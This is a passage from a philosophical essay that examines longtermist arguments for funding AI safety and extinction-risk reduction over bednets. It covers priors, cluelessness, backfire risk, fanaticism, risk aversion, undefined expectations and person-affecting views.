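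But this result depends on the prior's tail, the probability it assigns to extremely good projects. With the bell curve above, the probability that a project is 4,000 times as good as nets has more than three million zeros after the decimal point, and nobody should be that certain. Suppose instead that the bell curve describes orders of magnitude, with projects typically within a factor of ten of nets in either direction, and that the estimate of 4,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. About one project in 6,000 is then at least 4,000 times as good as nets. After the adjustment, the project has an even chance of being more than 5 times as good as nets. Its expected value is about 44 times theirs, because there is still a small chance that it is hundreds of times as good.

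The adjusted expected value also depends on the prior's spread. If the typical spread is a factor of three, the adjusted expected value is about 3 times that of nets, and if it is a factor of thirty, about 800 times. We can't use records of past charities to choose between these spreads, since no charity has data on how its work will change the number of people who live over the next million years.

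A longtermist may also object to shrinking the final figure. Most of the main estimate's margin of 4 × 10¹³ comes from the number of future lives, and she may have separate reasons to believe in a huge future. If she divides only her estimate of what the money does by a thousand, the main margin is still 4 × 10¹⁰, though the margin for a future confined to Earth falls from 4,000 to 4. Karnofsky's method can therefore seriously weaken the longtermist case that assumes an Earth-only future. Whether it defeats the larger estimates depends on whether we should have expected, before doing the calculation, that any project could be trillions of times as good as nets.

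### Can we compare guesses with measurements?

One critic of an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper thinks we shouldn't make such comparisons at all. In the draft, a hypothetical philanthropist called Shivani has $10,000 to give, which would save about three lives if she spent it on bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the same sum would be worth 100 lives if spent on grants to improve a future world government, and 100,000 if spent on AI safety. The critic objects that the figure for nets comes from careful measurement, while the other two rest on made-up numbers, and that multiplying invented probabilities doesn't produce knowledge. The critic adds that anyone free to invent probabilities could use the same method to justify taking money away from any charity.

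The three figures don't deserve equal trust, and the objection is strong against anyone who simply ranks them by size. But that doesn't mean Shivani should ignore the two guesses. If she gives to nets because she expects them to do more good overall, she is relying on a judgement about AI safety too. With 10¹⁴ future lives, she must believe that $1 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than 2.5 in a billion, and she has no measurement to support that either. If she marks down estimates that rest on poor evidence, as Karnofsky suggests, she can take the critic's point seriously and still make a choice.

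Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their numbers are arbitrary, but they reply that a belief can be unreasonable even if no conclusive argument refutes it.

Someone might also prefer nets because the odds are better known, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball would rather draw from an urn they know holds 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational, though they cite philosophers who defend it. They also argue that an altruist should care about how uncertain the state of the world is, rather than how uncertain her own contribution is.

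Suppose you will already receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. You can add a second $100 bet on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from the known urn. The bet on the unknown urn looks more ambiguous by itself, but it makes you certain to win $100. Similarly, a donation with very uncertain effects may not make humanity's prospects any more uncertain than they already are. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of extinction risk from about 1% to 50%, and see no reason why funding pandemic preparedness should widen that range. This is a good answer to an altruist who dislikes ambiguity, but it doesn't show that Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the benefit is accurate.

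### How often would we recognise a good option?

In "The Scope of Longtermism", Thorstad argues that we rarely have an option whose expected far-future benefits would far exceed any good we could do in the near future. The probability of a lasting effect may fall faster than the size of the effect grows, so that even a very large future adds little to the expected value. And where an action could have large lasting effects, we often have about as much reason to expect bad ones as good ones. Thorstad accepts that searching for dangerous asteroids may be an exception.

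If good options are rare, many people won't have one. A charity that works only on education, for example, may find nothing in its field with large and predictable far-future benefits. People with more freedom may have a good option but not know about it. Suppose a donor has a list of 1,000 projects that look equally promising. One saves 100 lives per $100, as AI safety does on the restricted estimate, and the others achieve nothing. If she picks at random, she saves 0.1 lives per $100 in expectation, four times as many as nets. If the list has 10,000 projects, she saves 0.01, fewer than nets.

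Greaves and MacAskill need only one good option, but the donor must have evidence that shows which project it is. A few of the other projects might make things worse, in which case picking at random could do more harm than good.

### Help, harm and the factor 1 − 2q

In her 2016 article "Cluelessness", Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of not knowing an action's long-run effects. In simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. The unforeseeable effects of a shopping trip are an example, and they seem to cancel out in expectation.

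Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think an action's long-run effects will be good and others to think they will be bad, and we can't tell how to weigh them against each other. AI safety may be an example. Better methods of controlling AI systems should prevent accidents, but they also make the systems more useful and profitable, which may speed up the development of systems that nobody can control. Some of the safety teams that Greaves and MacAskill mention work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build leading AI systems.

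If safety research speeds up progress, the added risk could easily outweigh the intended benefit. On the panel's estimates, raising the probability of the rapid scenario by one in 8,000 increases the risk by 0.001 percentage points, as much as the same rise for the slow scenario reduces it. If $1 billion of safety research had that side effect, the added risk would cancel the entire benefit that Greaves and MacAskill claim.

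Suppose an action backfires with probability q and otherwise succeeds, and that backfiring would do as much harm as success would do good. Its expected value is then (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times its value if success were certain. The table applies this factor to the restricted estimate that AI safety saves 100 lives per $100.

| Chance of backfiring | Multiplier | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 80 |
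| 30% | 0.4 | 40 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | −0.1 | −10 |

With a 45% chance of backfiring, the AI safety project still saves 400 times as many lives as nets, and it stays ahead even at 49.9%. If we start from the smaller margin of 34 that comes from a 1% credence in lasting safety, a 45% chance of backfiring reduces the margin to 3.4. If we also think the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, we multiply by another 0.2, and the margin falls below 1.

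The calculation also depends on the size of the possible harm. If failure would do twice as much harm as success would do good, the action breaks even when q is one third and is clearly harmful when q is 45%.

Greaves and MacAskill address whether our actions help or harm mainly in their discussion of simple cluelessness. They say that the purpose of funding AI safety is to make AI safer, and that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". This is a reasonable starting point, since people who try to achieve something usually make it somewhat more likely. But it is weaker support when nobody receives any feedback. Someone who raises the risk of extinction from 1% to 1.001% will never find out, while an engineer who makes a bridge less safe eventually will.

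Research may help even if the average chance of backfiring is 50%. Suppose a project's q is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. Funding it now has an expected value of zero. If a study could show which figure is right, a donor could fund the project only when q was 30%, and her expected benefit would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the project's full effect. That is a good reason to study the side effects of AI safety work before spending billions on it, if a study could find them.

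### When the probability is a range

So far q has been a single number. Many philosophers think it is unreasonable to have an exact credence when the evidence is vague, and that we should use a range instead. If q ranges from 40% to 60%, the multiplier ranges from 0.2 to −0.2, and the effect of spending $100 on AI safety ranges from 20 lives saved to 20 lives lost. A larger future widens this range but doesn't settle whether the spending saves or loses lives. With 10²⁴ future lives, the range is from 200 billion lives saved to 200 billion lost.

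Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" combines such ranges with a decision rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between a charity that distributes bednets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives from malaria has enormous and obscure indirect effects, and perhaps neither charity has the higher expected value on every reasonable view of those effects. It would then be permissible to give to either, though most effective altruists think nets are obviously better. The same reasoning would make it permissible to fund AI safety or not to.

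This threatens strong longtermism, which needs a definite ranking, though it doesn't show that longtermists are doing anything wrong. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their claim is "not determinately true" if the range of reasonable views includes some on which the far-future benefits are no larger than those of nets. They reply that no reasonable range includes a view on which spending on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives per $100, but they are less sure of this than of their claim that 0.001 is unreasonable as a single estimate.

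Their example concerns a benefit that is too small, but an effect in the wrong direction is a harder problem. A critic who uses ranges only has to say that the evidence doesn't rule out AI safety work being as likely to backfire as to succeed. If the chance of backfiring were between 40% and 49%, AI safety would save between 2 and 20 lives per $100 and beat nets throughout the range. If it were between 40% and 51%, there would be no verdict. The dispute is therefore over a few percentage points at the top of the range.

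A longtermist can fairly object that if it is arbitrary to set q at 45%, it seems just as arbitrary to cap the range at 51%. She may prefer to average over the range, but then she has to choose weights. With either method, she needs an argument that this particular project is more likely to help than to harm, and she can't get one from the number of future people.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

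Some of the most important consequences of our actions may be ones nobody has imagined. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of longtermists in the Middle Ages. Their best option might have been to speed up the scientific and industrial revolutions, but that wouldn't have occurred to them. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and we may be making mistakes just as large.

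Greaves and MacAskill call this conscious unawareness and don't think it requires a new way of making decisions. They say that all our models leave out detail, and that thinking through the detail might change our minds just as new information might. We can represent the possibilities we have missed by adding one more to the list, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". We can also still compare the options we have thought of, even if they don't include the best ones.

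We can add a catch-all possibility to the list and assign it a probability, but we also need to know how good each action would be if that possibility came true. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in a 2025 series of essays on the EA Forum that we usually have no basis for a precise answer, or for assuming that the unknown effects of two actions are equal. He concludes that someone who cares impartially about everyone's welfare should often suspend judgement about which action is better.

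Suppose, for example, that the outcomes we have thought of have a total probability of 90%, and a project is worth 1 unit on average if one of them occurs. The catch-all has the remaining 10%, and we know only that the project's value in that case lies between −20 and 20. The project's expected value then lies between 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, so we can't say whether it is good, even though its average value across the outcomes we have thought of is positive.

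Greaves and MacAskill could reply that the interval is too wide, or that we should expect the unknown effects to average out to zero. But their medieval example suggests that we aren't completely ignorant of those effects, as we would be if averaging them to zero were the natural choice. If thoughtful people with long-term aims have often backed causes that now look harmful, that is some evidence for raising q towards 50%. It is hard to say how far, since people have also started projects with long-term aims that went well, such as the Spaceguard Survey. The side effects of cataloguing asteroids are probably easier to foresee than those of changing how a powerful new technology develops.

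### Is giving to the near future any safer?

Donors discouraged by all this may buy bednets instead, but bednets may also have long-term effects. A child who survives malaria may have children of her own, and her survival may affect wages, emissions and politics long after the donors have died. Greaves and MacAskill leave out these later effects and say that, for all they have shown, distributing bednets could be the best way to improve the far future. They think this is unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help people in a million years.

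The later effects of nets could be large even if we ignore them. On Alexandrie and Eden's assumptions about family size and wages, saving lives could add 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives per $100 in the long run. Suppose we think there is a 40 to 60% chance that the larger population would be bad, and that the harm would then be as great as the benefit would otherwise have been. The expected value of nets could then be anywhere from minus 55 billion to plus 55 billion lives per $100. The 0.025 lives per $100 that GiveWell can measure would barely change the total.

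Cluelessness therefore doesn't show that bed nets do more good than AI safety work. If it undermines the comparison, it does so by making the total effects of both uncertain, so someone who ranks charities by their total effects is no more justified in recommending bed nets than AI safety work.

A donor can still choose nets if she adopts a different rule. She might ignore effects whose direction she can't judge and act on the rest, or she might think she owes help to people whose needs she can see. The first rule is intuitive, and most of us follow something like it in everyday life, but its result depends on how she groups the effects. If she treats everything after 2126 as one group, she can't judge the direction of the overall effect, so she ignores it. If she considers extinction separately, she may think that funding pandemic preparedness makes it slightly less likely, and under the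 rule she must then count every life that depends on avoiding extinction.

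## Should a tiny chance of a vast payoff decide what to do?

A donor may be confident that her gift is more likely to help than to harm, yet hesitate because it will almost certainly change nothing. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety, a $100 gift lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, while $100 spent on bednets has about a 1 in 40 chance of saving a life. Expected value theory ranks options by expected value alone. Even on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the AI safety gift has 4,000 times the expected value of the bednet gift. The ratio would be the same if the chance were a billion times smaller and the future a billion times larger.

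### From Pascal's mugging to fanaticism

Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows how this reasoning can favor giving your wallet to someone who is almost certainly lying. In the philosopher Petra Kosonen's retelling, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he isn't, handing it over is worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 1,000 happy days in expectation. If you think the chance is lower, he can promise enough extra days to make up for it.

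In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, you win 2ⁿ units of value. You have a ½ chance of winning 2 units, a ¼ chance of winning 4, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and if you maximize expected value, you should give up any finite amount to play. Yet you have a ½ chance of winning only 2 units, and only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than 1,000.

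Both cases rely on fanaticism, which *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends for every probability above zero. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, such computers might run infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but argues that every way of avoiding it is worse.

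### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why fanaticism is so hard to avoid. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. If you accept, he then offers a hundred years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the years by ten and the probability by only 0.999. But after 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

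There are only three ways to respond.

1. Accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Each trade was an improvement, so the last ticket really is better than the first.

2. Be timid. A timid theory says that somewhere along the way, a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, no matter how large.

3. Give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

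Beckstead and Thomas leave the third response aside and compare the drawbacks of the other two. Timidity seems sensible when the payoff is already enormous, but it also affects modest and unlikely payoffs. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Now change the prize so that, if you win, you have a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is clearly better. Repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise save nobody. On a timid theory, this may be no better than the original raffle, in which case at least one of the changes wasn't an improvement.

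The most natural reason to be timid is that value has an upper limit. But then the good we can do depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would achieve almost nothing if enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. An upper limit can also make people absurdly cautious. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would take you very close to it, and you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. The second gives you either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The extra second of misery might then matter more than the extra 70 orders of magnitude of happy life. A lower limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, since another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter any less when there have already been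 many.

Fanaticism has its own problems. If A and B are separate St Petersburg games with the same odds and prizes, whatever B pays is finite, so you would rather have a fresh chance to play A. This seems to imply that A is better than B, even though the two games are identical. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory has this problem or a worse one. Either some gamble is better than each of its own possible results, or one option can fail to be at least as good as another even though it does at least as well whatever happens.

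### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson doesn't think we should trust the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat a 1% chance as zero will also dislike a theory on which a one-in-a-trillion chance matters.

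His strongest argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose you reject fanaticism, so you prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives. You care about total value across all of history, and you are very uncertain about how good life was in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough and the payoff is large enough, the long shot gives you a better chance of reaching every possible level of total value, so it must be the better option overall. But you know that if you spent years studying the Indus Valley, you would prefer the sure thing whatever you discovered. It seems irrational for your choice to depend on doing the research when you already know what you would conclude from it.

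The uncertainty has to be enormous. For a chance of one in a trillion, one suitable distribution puts half its probability more than a trillion lives from the middle estimate. Nobody is that unsure about the Indus Valley, but Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets could play the same role, at least for chances as small as one in a billion.

A fanatic has a similar problem with the two St Petersburg games, though. She knows that once she learned B's result, whatever it was, she would want to swap it for A, yet she still can't conclude that A is better now. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Wilkinson's argument and the one about remote galaxies. He finds that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism, though narrower versions support it. So these arguments give a reason to take fanaticism seriously,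 but they don't show that it is true.

### Ignoring very small chances

The obvious alternative is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith argues for this from the limits of human decision-makers. Nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for making decisions must tolerate small errors. Everyone may ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero, and a tolerant rule must therefore also let us ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that we can apply the same tolerance to the new rule. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. (Smith himself prefers a version in which ε varies from case to case, which is compatible with fanaticism.)

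Bradley Monton argues that life is too short for a common defence of expected value theory to cover long shots. The defence is that the average result of many independent gambles comes close to their expected value. But a one-in-a-trillion gamble succeeds only about once in a trillion attempts, far more than anyone can make in one life. Wilkinson accepts that this argument may hold for a person choosing for her own sake. He objects that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so the long shots can average out across all of them.

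His reply works for gambles on separate events, but it works less well for extinction, because there is only one human future. If ten million people each give $100 to AI safety, they jointly buy one chance in 100,000 of making a difference, rather than ten million independent gambles of which a few succeed.

Any fixed cut-off also creates a sudden jump. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a rule ignores probabilities below some threshold, then saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under it is no better than saving one life with a probability just over it. The result can also depend on how we describe outcomes. "Ten more happy years" may have a probability of one half, but every detailed way of spending those years has a tiny probability, and a naive rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst results whose combined probability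 falls below the threshold, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description but not the sudden jump. People who ignore small probabilities may also be open to money pumps, in which they accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

### A billion dollars or a hundred

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that a person who ignores small probabilities should still be a longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill respond to the charge of fanaticism by saying that we may have to accept fanaticism because the alternatives are so unattractive. They also say that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the charge to apply.

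We can check this with their own figures. The table shows how much each programme lowers the risk of extinction (or, for AI, of a catastrophe at least as bad) and whether the reduction is above a cut-off of one in a billion.

| Spending | Reduction in risk | Survives the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Pandemic preparedness, $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | Yes |
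| Spaceguard Survey, $71 million (past) | About 1 in 2.8 billion | No |
| Detecting the remaining asteroids, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | No |
| AI safety, $100 | 1 in a trillion | No |

The reply succeeds for a society spending $1 billion on AI safety, since a chance of one in 100,000 is ten thousand times the cut-off of one in a billion. But both asteroid programmes, which have the best evidence behind them, fall below the cut-off, and so does the $100 gift. A donor would have to give $100,000 to reach it.

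Ignoring tiny chances creates a puzzle for small donors. Ten million gifts of $100 add up to $1 billion, which saves a billion lives in expectation on the restricted estimate. If every donor ignores her own chance of making a difference, each concludes that her gift is worthless, and together they fail to fund something they all think a government should fund. They could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then someone has to decide who belongs to it. If the group includes everyone who might ever pay a mugger, the same reasoning may also favor paying the mugger.

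A better solution is to apply the cut-off to the probabilities of outcomes rather than to changes in those probabilities. Survival and extinction are both far more likely than one in a billion, whether or not the donor gives. Her gift raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 99.9% to 99.9000000001%, and that increase still counts if we ignore only improbable outcomes. We can still dismiss the mugger, because a thousand quadrillion happy days is improbable whatever we do.

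This version preserves the case for the $100 gift but could rule out the largest estimates of future lives. Even Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate relies on a one-in-a-billion credence in space settlement, so a cut-off at one in a million would leave only the part that depends on Earth. The restricted estimate passes the cut-off because it relies on a 0.1% chance of a very long future on Earth. The rule still permits acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance of making a difference, so it doesn't answer people who object to that.

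The argument's dependence on tiny probabilities therefore varies with our starting beliefs. For someone who gives a 1% credence to lasting safety after one more dangerous century, $1 billion has about an 8 in 100 million chance of saving a very long future, which is small but well above one in a billion. On the cautious figures in Tarsney's model, a society would have to spend $50 billion to raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion. If the value comes from his one-in-a-million credence in fast settlement and few later catastrophes, $1 million has only a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving such a future. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on them.

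### Risk aversion

People who find a cut-off too crude may prefer to give long shots less weight than their probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that does this by making an outcome's weight depend on its rank among the possible results. We start with the value of the worst outcome, since we are sure to do at least that well. For each step up to a better outcome, we add the improvement times r(p), where p is the chance of getting that outcome or a better one and r represents our attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use r(p) = p².

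Suppose a rescue has a 50% chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is 50 lives. With r(p) = p², it is worth

0 + (½)² × 100 = 25 lives

so the risk-averse person would rather save 26 people for certain.

Risk aversion of this kind doesn't get rid of fanaticism. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as one in 10²⁴, but a payoff a trillion times larger makes up for it. Risk aversion can still reverse the ranking when the future is only moderately large. If a society applies this weighting to the difference its money makes, spending $1 billion on AI safety for a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives is worth 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁴ = 10,000 lives. Spending the same amount on bed nets would save 250,000 lives with near certainty, so nets are 25 times as good. But with 10²⁴ future lives, AI safety is 400 million times as good as nets.

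A society might instead apply the weighting to how well the whole future goes. Richard Pettigrew, in "Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?" (2024), argues that this can reverse the longtermist case for preventing extinction. If the future could be terrible as well as wonderful, a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the terrible possibilities, which extinction would prevent.

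An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a vast good future, worth 1 unit, and a 2% chance of an equally vast bad one, worth −1. The remaining 88% goes to futures so small by comparison that we can count them as 0, which is also the value of extinction. The expected value of survival is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, so it is better than extinction. With r(p) = p², survival is worth

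−1 + (0.98)² × 1 + (0.10)² × 1 = −0.03

and extinction is better, even though a good future is five times as likely as a bad one. On these figures, every increase in humanity's chance of survival makes the overall prospect worse.

The result depends on the probabilities. If there were a 60% chance of a vast good future and a 40% chance of a vast bad one, certain survival would be worth −0.28, which is again worse than extinction. But raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would now be a slight improvement. Someone can therefore prefer certain extinction to certain survival and still have reason to fund small reductions in a low risk of extinction, which is the choice longtermists face.

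It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, notes that Buchak's theory is about how an agent pursues her own ends, whereas a risk-averse ethics would impose one attitude on everyone, including people who don't share it. He adds that anyone who sums welfare and is averse to risk must break at least one very plausible principle. And even if extinction were the better outcome, bringing it about would mean killing billions of people, which most moral views forbid. Pettigrew's argument is more a reason to doubt that we should combine total utilitarianism with strong risk aversion than a reason to hasten extinction.

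### When there is no average

We have assumed so far that the future has an expected value, even if we can't agree on the number. Wilkinson (2026) argues that it may not have one. This can happen even when every possible outcome has finite value.

The Cauchy distribution is the simplest illustration. It gives each value v a probability density of

1 ÷ π(1 + v²)

On a graph, the standard Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve centred on zero, with half of the probability between −1 and 1. But its tails shrink so slowly that extreme values matter however far out we go. To find the average, we multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. Positive values up to 10 contribute 0.73, those up to a million contribute 4.4, and those up to a trillion contribute 8.8. The positive total grows without limit, and the negative total falls without limit in the same way.

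The answer depends on how we extend the sum. Because the curve is symmetrical, we get zero if we extend the sum equally far in both directions. If we always go ten times as far up as down, we get 0.73, and other choices give other answers. We couldn't find the answer by sampling either, because the average of a million draws from this distribution is as unpredictable as a single draw.

Wilkinson offers a speculative model in which the value of the future has no defined average. Our descendants spread into many separate settlements, and the accelerating expansion of the universe carries these so far apart that no disaster in one can reach another. Each settlement may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The more settlements there are, the less likely they are to all disappear. The settlements' combined lifespan is then finite, but very large totals are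 too probable for the average to exist. Life in the settlements might be good or bad on average, so the distribution of value has a slowly shrinking tail in both directions.

If this model has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, the whole future has no defined expected value, whatever the other models predict. A billionth of infinity is still infinite, so the good tail contributes infinite positive value and the bad tail infinite negative value. Expected value theory then can't rank saving a child above doing nothing, because adding one life to an undefined total leaves it undefined. It can't even rank two breakfast cereals with exactly the same prospects as equally good. Neither Greaves and MacAskill's ratio nor the critic's smaller one has any meaning in that case.

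A sceptic may reply that physics must limit how much life there can be. Wilkinson thinks it may well do so, but doubts that we know it does. Even if we did, the average would depend heavily on where the limit was. In the model he uses, raising the limit a hundredfold makes the good tail's contribution about ten times larger.

### Wilkinson's repair

Risk aversion would solve the problem by shrinking the extreme payoffs. If we replace every value in the Cauchy distribution with the square root of its absolute value and keep the original sign, the positive half contributes about 0.71 to the average and the negative half about −0.71, so the average is zero. Wilkinson wants to show that people who reject risk aversion can solve the problem another way.

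He considers several extensions of expected value theory. Relative Expectation Theory, which Mark Colyvan proposed, lines up the possible results of two options from worst to best and compares them at each percentile. This is enough to show that saving a child is better than doing nothing, since every percentile improves by one life. But it has no answer when two options differ in the probability of extinction. Wilkinson's preferred theory, Invariant Value Theory*, makes the same comparison but first trims an equal sliver of probability from each end. It then lets the slivers shrink to nothing. Option A is at least as good as option B if

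lim (ε → 0) ∫ [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP ≥ 0

where P runs from ε to 1 − ε and v_A(P) is the value at percentile P of option A's results. For the Cauchy distribution, the trimmed halves always cancel, so the game is worth exactly zero. With 5 units added to every outcome, it is worth 5.

The theory violates Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, a 50% chance of A is better than a 50% chance of B when the other half of each gamble is the same. Trimming both ends equally may also look arbitrary. Wilkinson replies that no other order of trimming always gives the intuitively right value to a symmetrical gamble. He concedes that this theory, too, could fail under more complicated models of the future.

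Under this repair, if the future's tails are slightly heavier on the good side, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now, however large. A $100 gift that lowered extinction risk by one in a trillion would be better than saving everyone on Earth from poverty. It would also be infinitely better than buying bednets, whatever the cost-effectiveness estimates. But if the tails are heavier on the bad side, or if the gift is slightly more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the same gift is worse than any finite harm. The choice therefore depends entirely on whether the effect is good or bad, which is the part of the argument we know least about.

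### If infinite value is possible

Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside, but Beckstead and Thomas show why a fanatic can't easily do so. A fanatic thinks that any chance of a large enough finite payoff, however tiny, is better than any sure finite good. The same chance of an infinite payoff must be at least as good as the chance of the finite one, since infinite is better than finite. So any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any sure finite good. They call this infinity obsession.

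Infinite payoffs don't automatically favour longtermist projects, because every option has some chance of leading to one. For example, a child whom bednets save from malaria might grow up to discover how to make positronium computers, which might make an infinite payoff possible. If there is any chance of that, bednets have infinite expected value. The same reasoning applies to AI safety research and even to spending the day in bed, so expected value theory ranks all three as equal. If each could also lead to infinite suffering, their expected values are undefined.

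We could compare the options by how much they raise the probability of infinite good and lower the probability of infinite harm. The difference between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ future lives would then no longer matter, and neither would the 0.025 lives that $100 spent on nets can save. Preventing extinction might still be the better option, since an extinct species can't create anything, but no survey, trial or forecast helps us estimate these probabilities. Bostrom has suggested a rule that compares options by their finite outcomes alone. The numbers of lives would matter again under this rule, but it ignores the outcomes that a consistent fanatic should care about most.

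## What remains if future lives, or sums of small benefits, count for less?

Most of the estimates so far treat creating a happy life as being as valuable as saving one. In the AI safety example with 10¹⁴ future lives, $1 billion saves a billion lives in expectation, but at most 80,000 of them belong to the eight billion people alive today. Nearly all the others would never exist if humanity died out, so the case for preventing extinction depends heavily on whether their absence would make the world worse.

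### Is it good to create happy people?

Bramble thinks it would not, and he answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first starts from the intuition that extinction would be terrible even if it harmed nobody, as in Temkin's case of the pill. Bramble replies with two cases. In one, humanity reaches a utopia many millennia from now. Everyone has the best life possible, nothing remains to discover or achieve, and people unanimously decide to have no children. In the other, you have a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody can ever visit or contact, and you put it down and get on with your life. Bramble finds nothing to regret in the first case or bad in the second, although trillions of happy lives go unlived in both.

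He concludes that Temkin's case troubles us because it is sad when the human story stops halfway, and that we mistake this sadness for badness. If an old woman dies with no living friends or relatives and someone throws away her most precious possessions, that is sad, but he thinks it makes nothing worse.

His cases are weaker than they look. The utopians all agree to stop, and respect for their choice could explain why we don't object. The wand case suggests that nobody has a duty to create happy beings, but using the wand might still make the universe better.

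The second argument is that if creating a miserable life is bad, creating a happy one must be good. Many philosophers deny that the two cases are symmetrical. Bramble accepts the symmetry but denies that creating a miserable being is bad, on the grounds that the being would not otherwise have existed and so is no worse off. He imagines Billy, who can earn a large reward by waving a wand that creates a miserable being, and who cheers up when he hears that this harms nobody. Bramble thinks Billy is a dreadful person but that his act would not make the world worse. This is hard to accept. The obvious complaint about Billy is that he doesn't care about the suffering he would cause, and if that suffering doesn't count against the act, it is unclear why a decent person should mind it.

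Bramble still wants humanity to survive. He suspects that people who understood its history and felt appropriately about it would sacrifice quite a lot to keep it going. But they would want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible to exist, so their concern gives no reason to multiply the value of survival by 10¹⁴.

Someone unsure who is right might act on a small credence that happy lives add value. If happy lives do add value, AI safety saves 100 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, so a credence of one in 4,000 is enough for AI safety to match bednets. This reasoning treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, which is controversial. Bramble answers that this probability is too low to take into account, but his cases don't justify that much confidence.

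### Person-affecting views and the asymmetry

Many people who hold the person-affecting view that the absence of later generations is no loss also accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. This fits the common judgements that a couple who know their child would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive, and that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by remaining childless.

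The asymmetry has awkward results when applied to the whole future. Suppose one future person in a thousand would have a life worse than nothing. Among 10¹⁴ people, that makes 10¹¹ miserable lives. If happy future lives count for nothing, the size of the future population counts against survival. Spending $1 billion to lower extinction risk by one in 100,000 would save at most 80,000 present people and add a million miserable lives in expectation.

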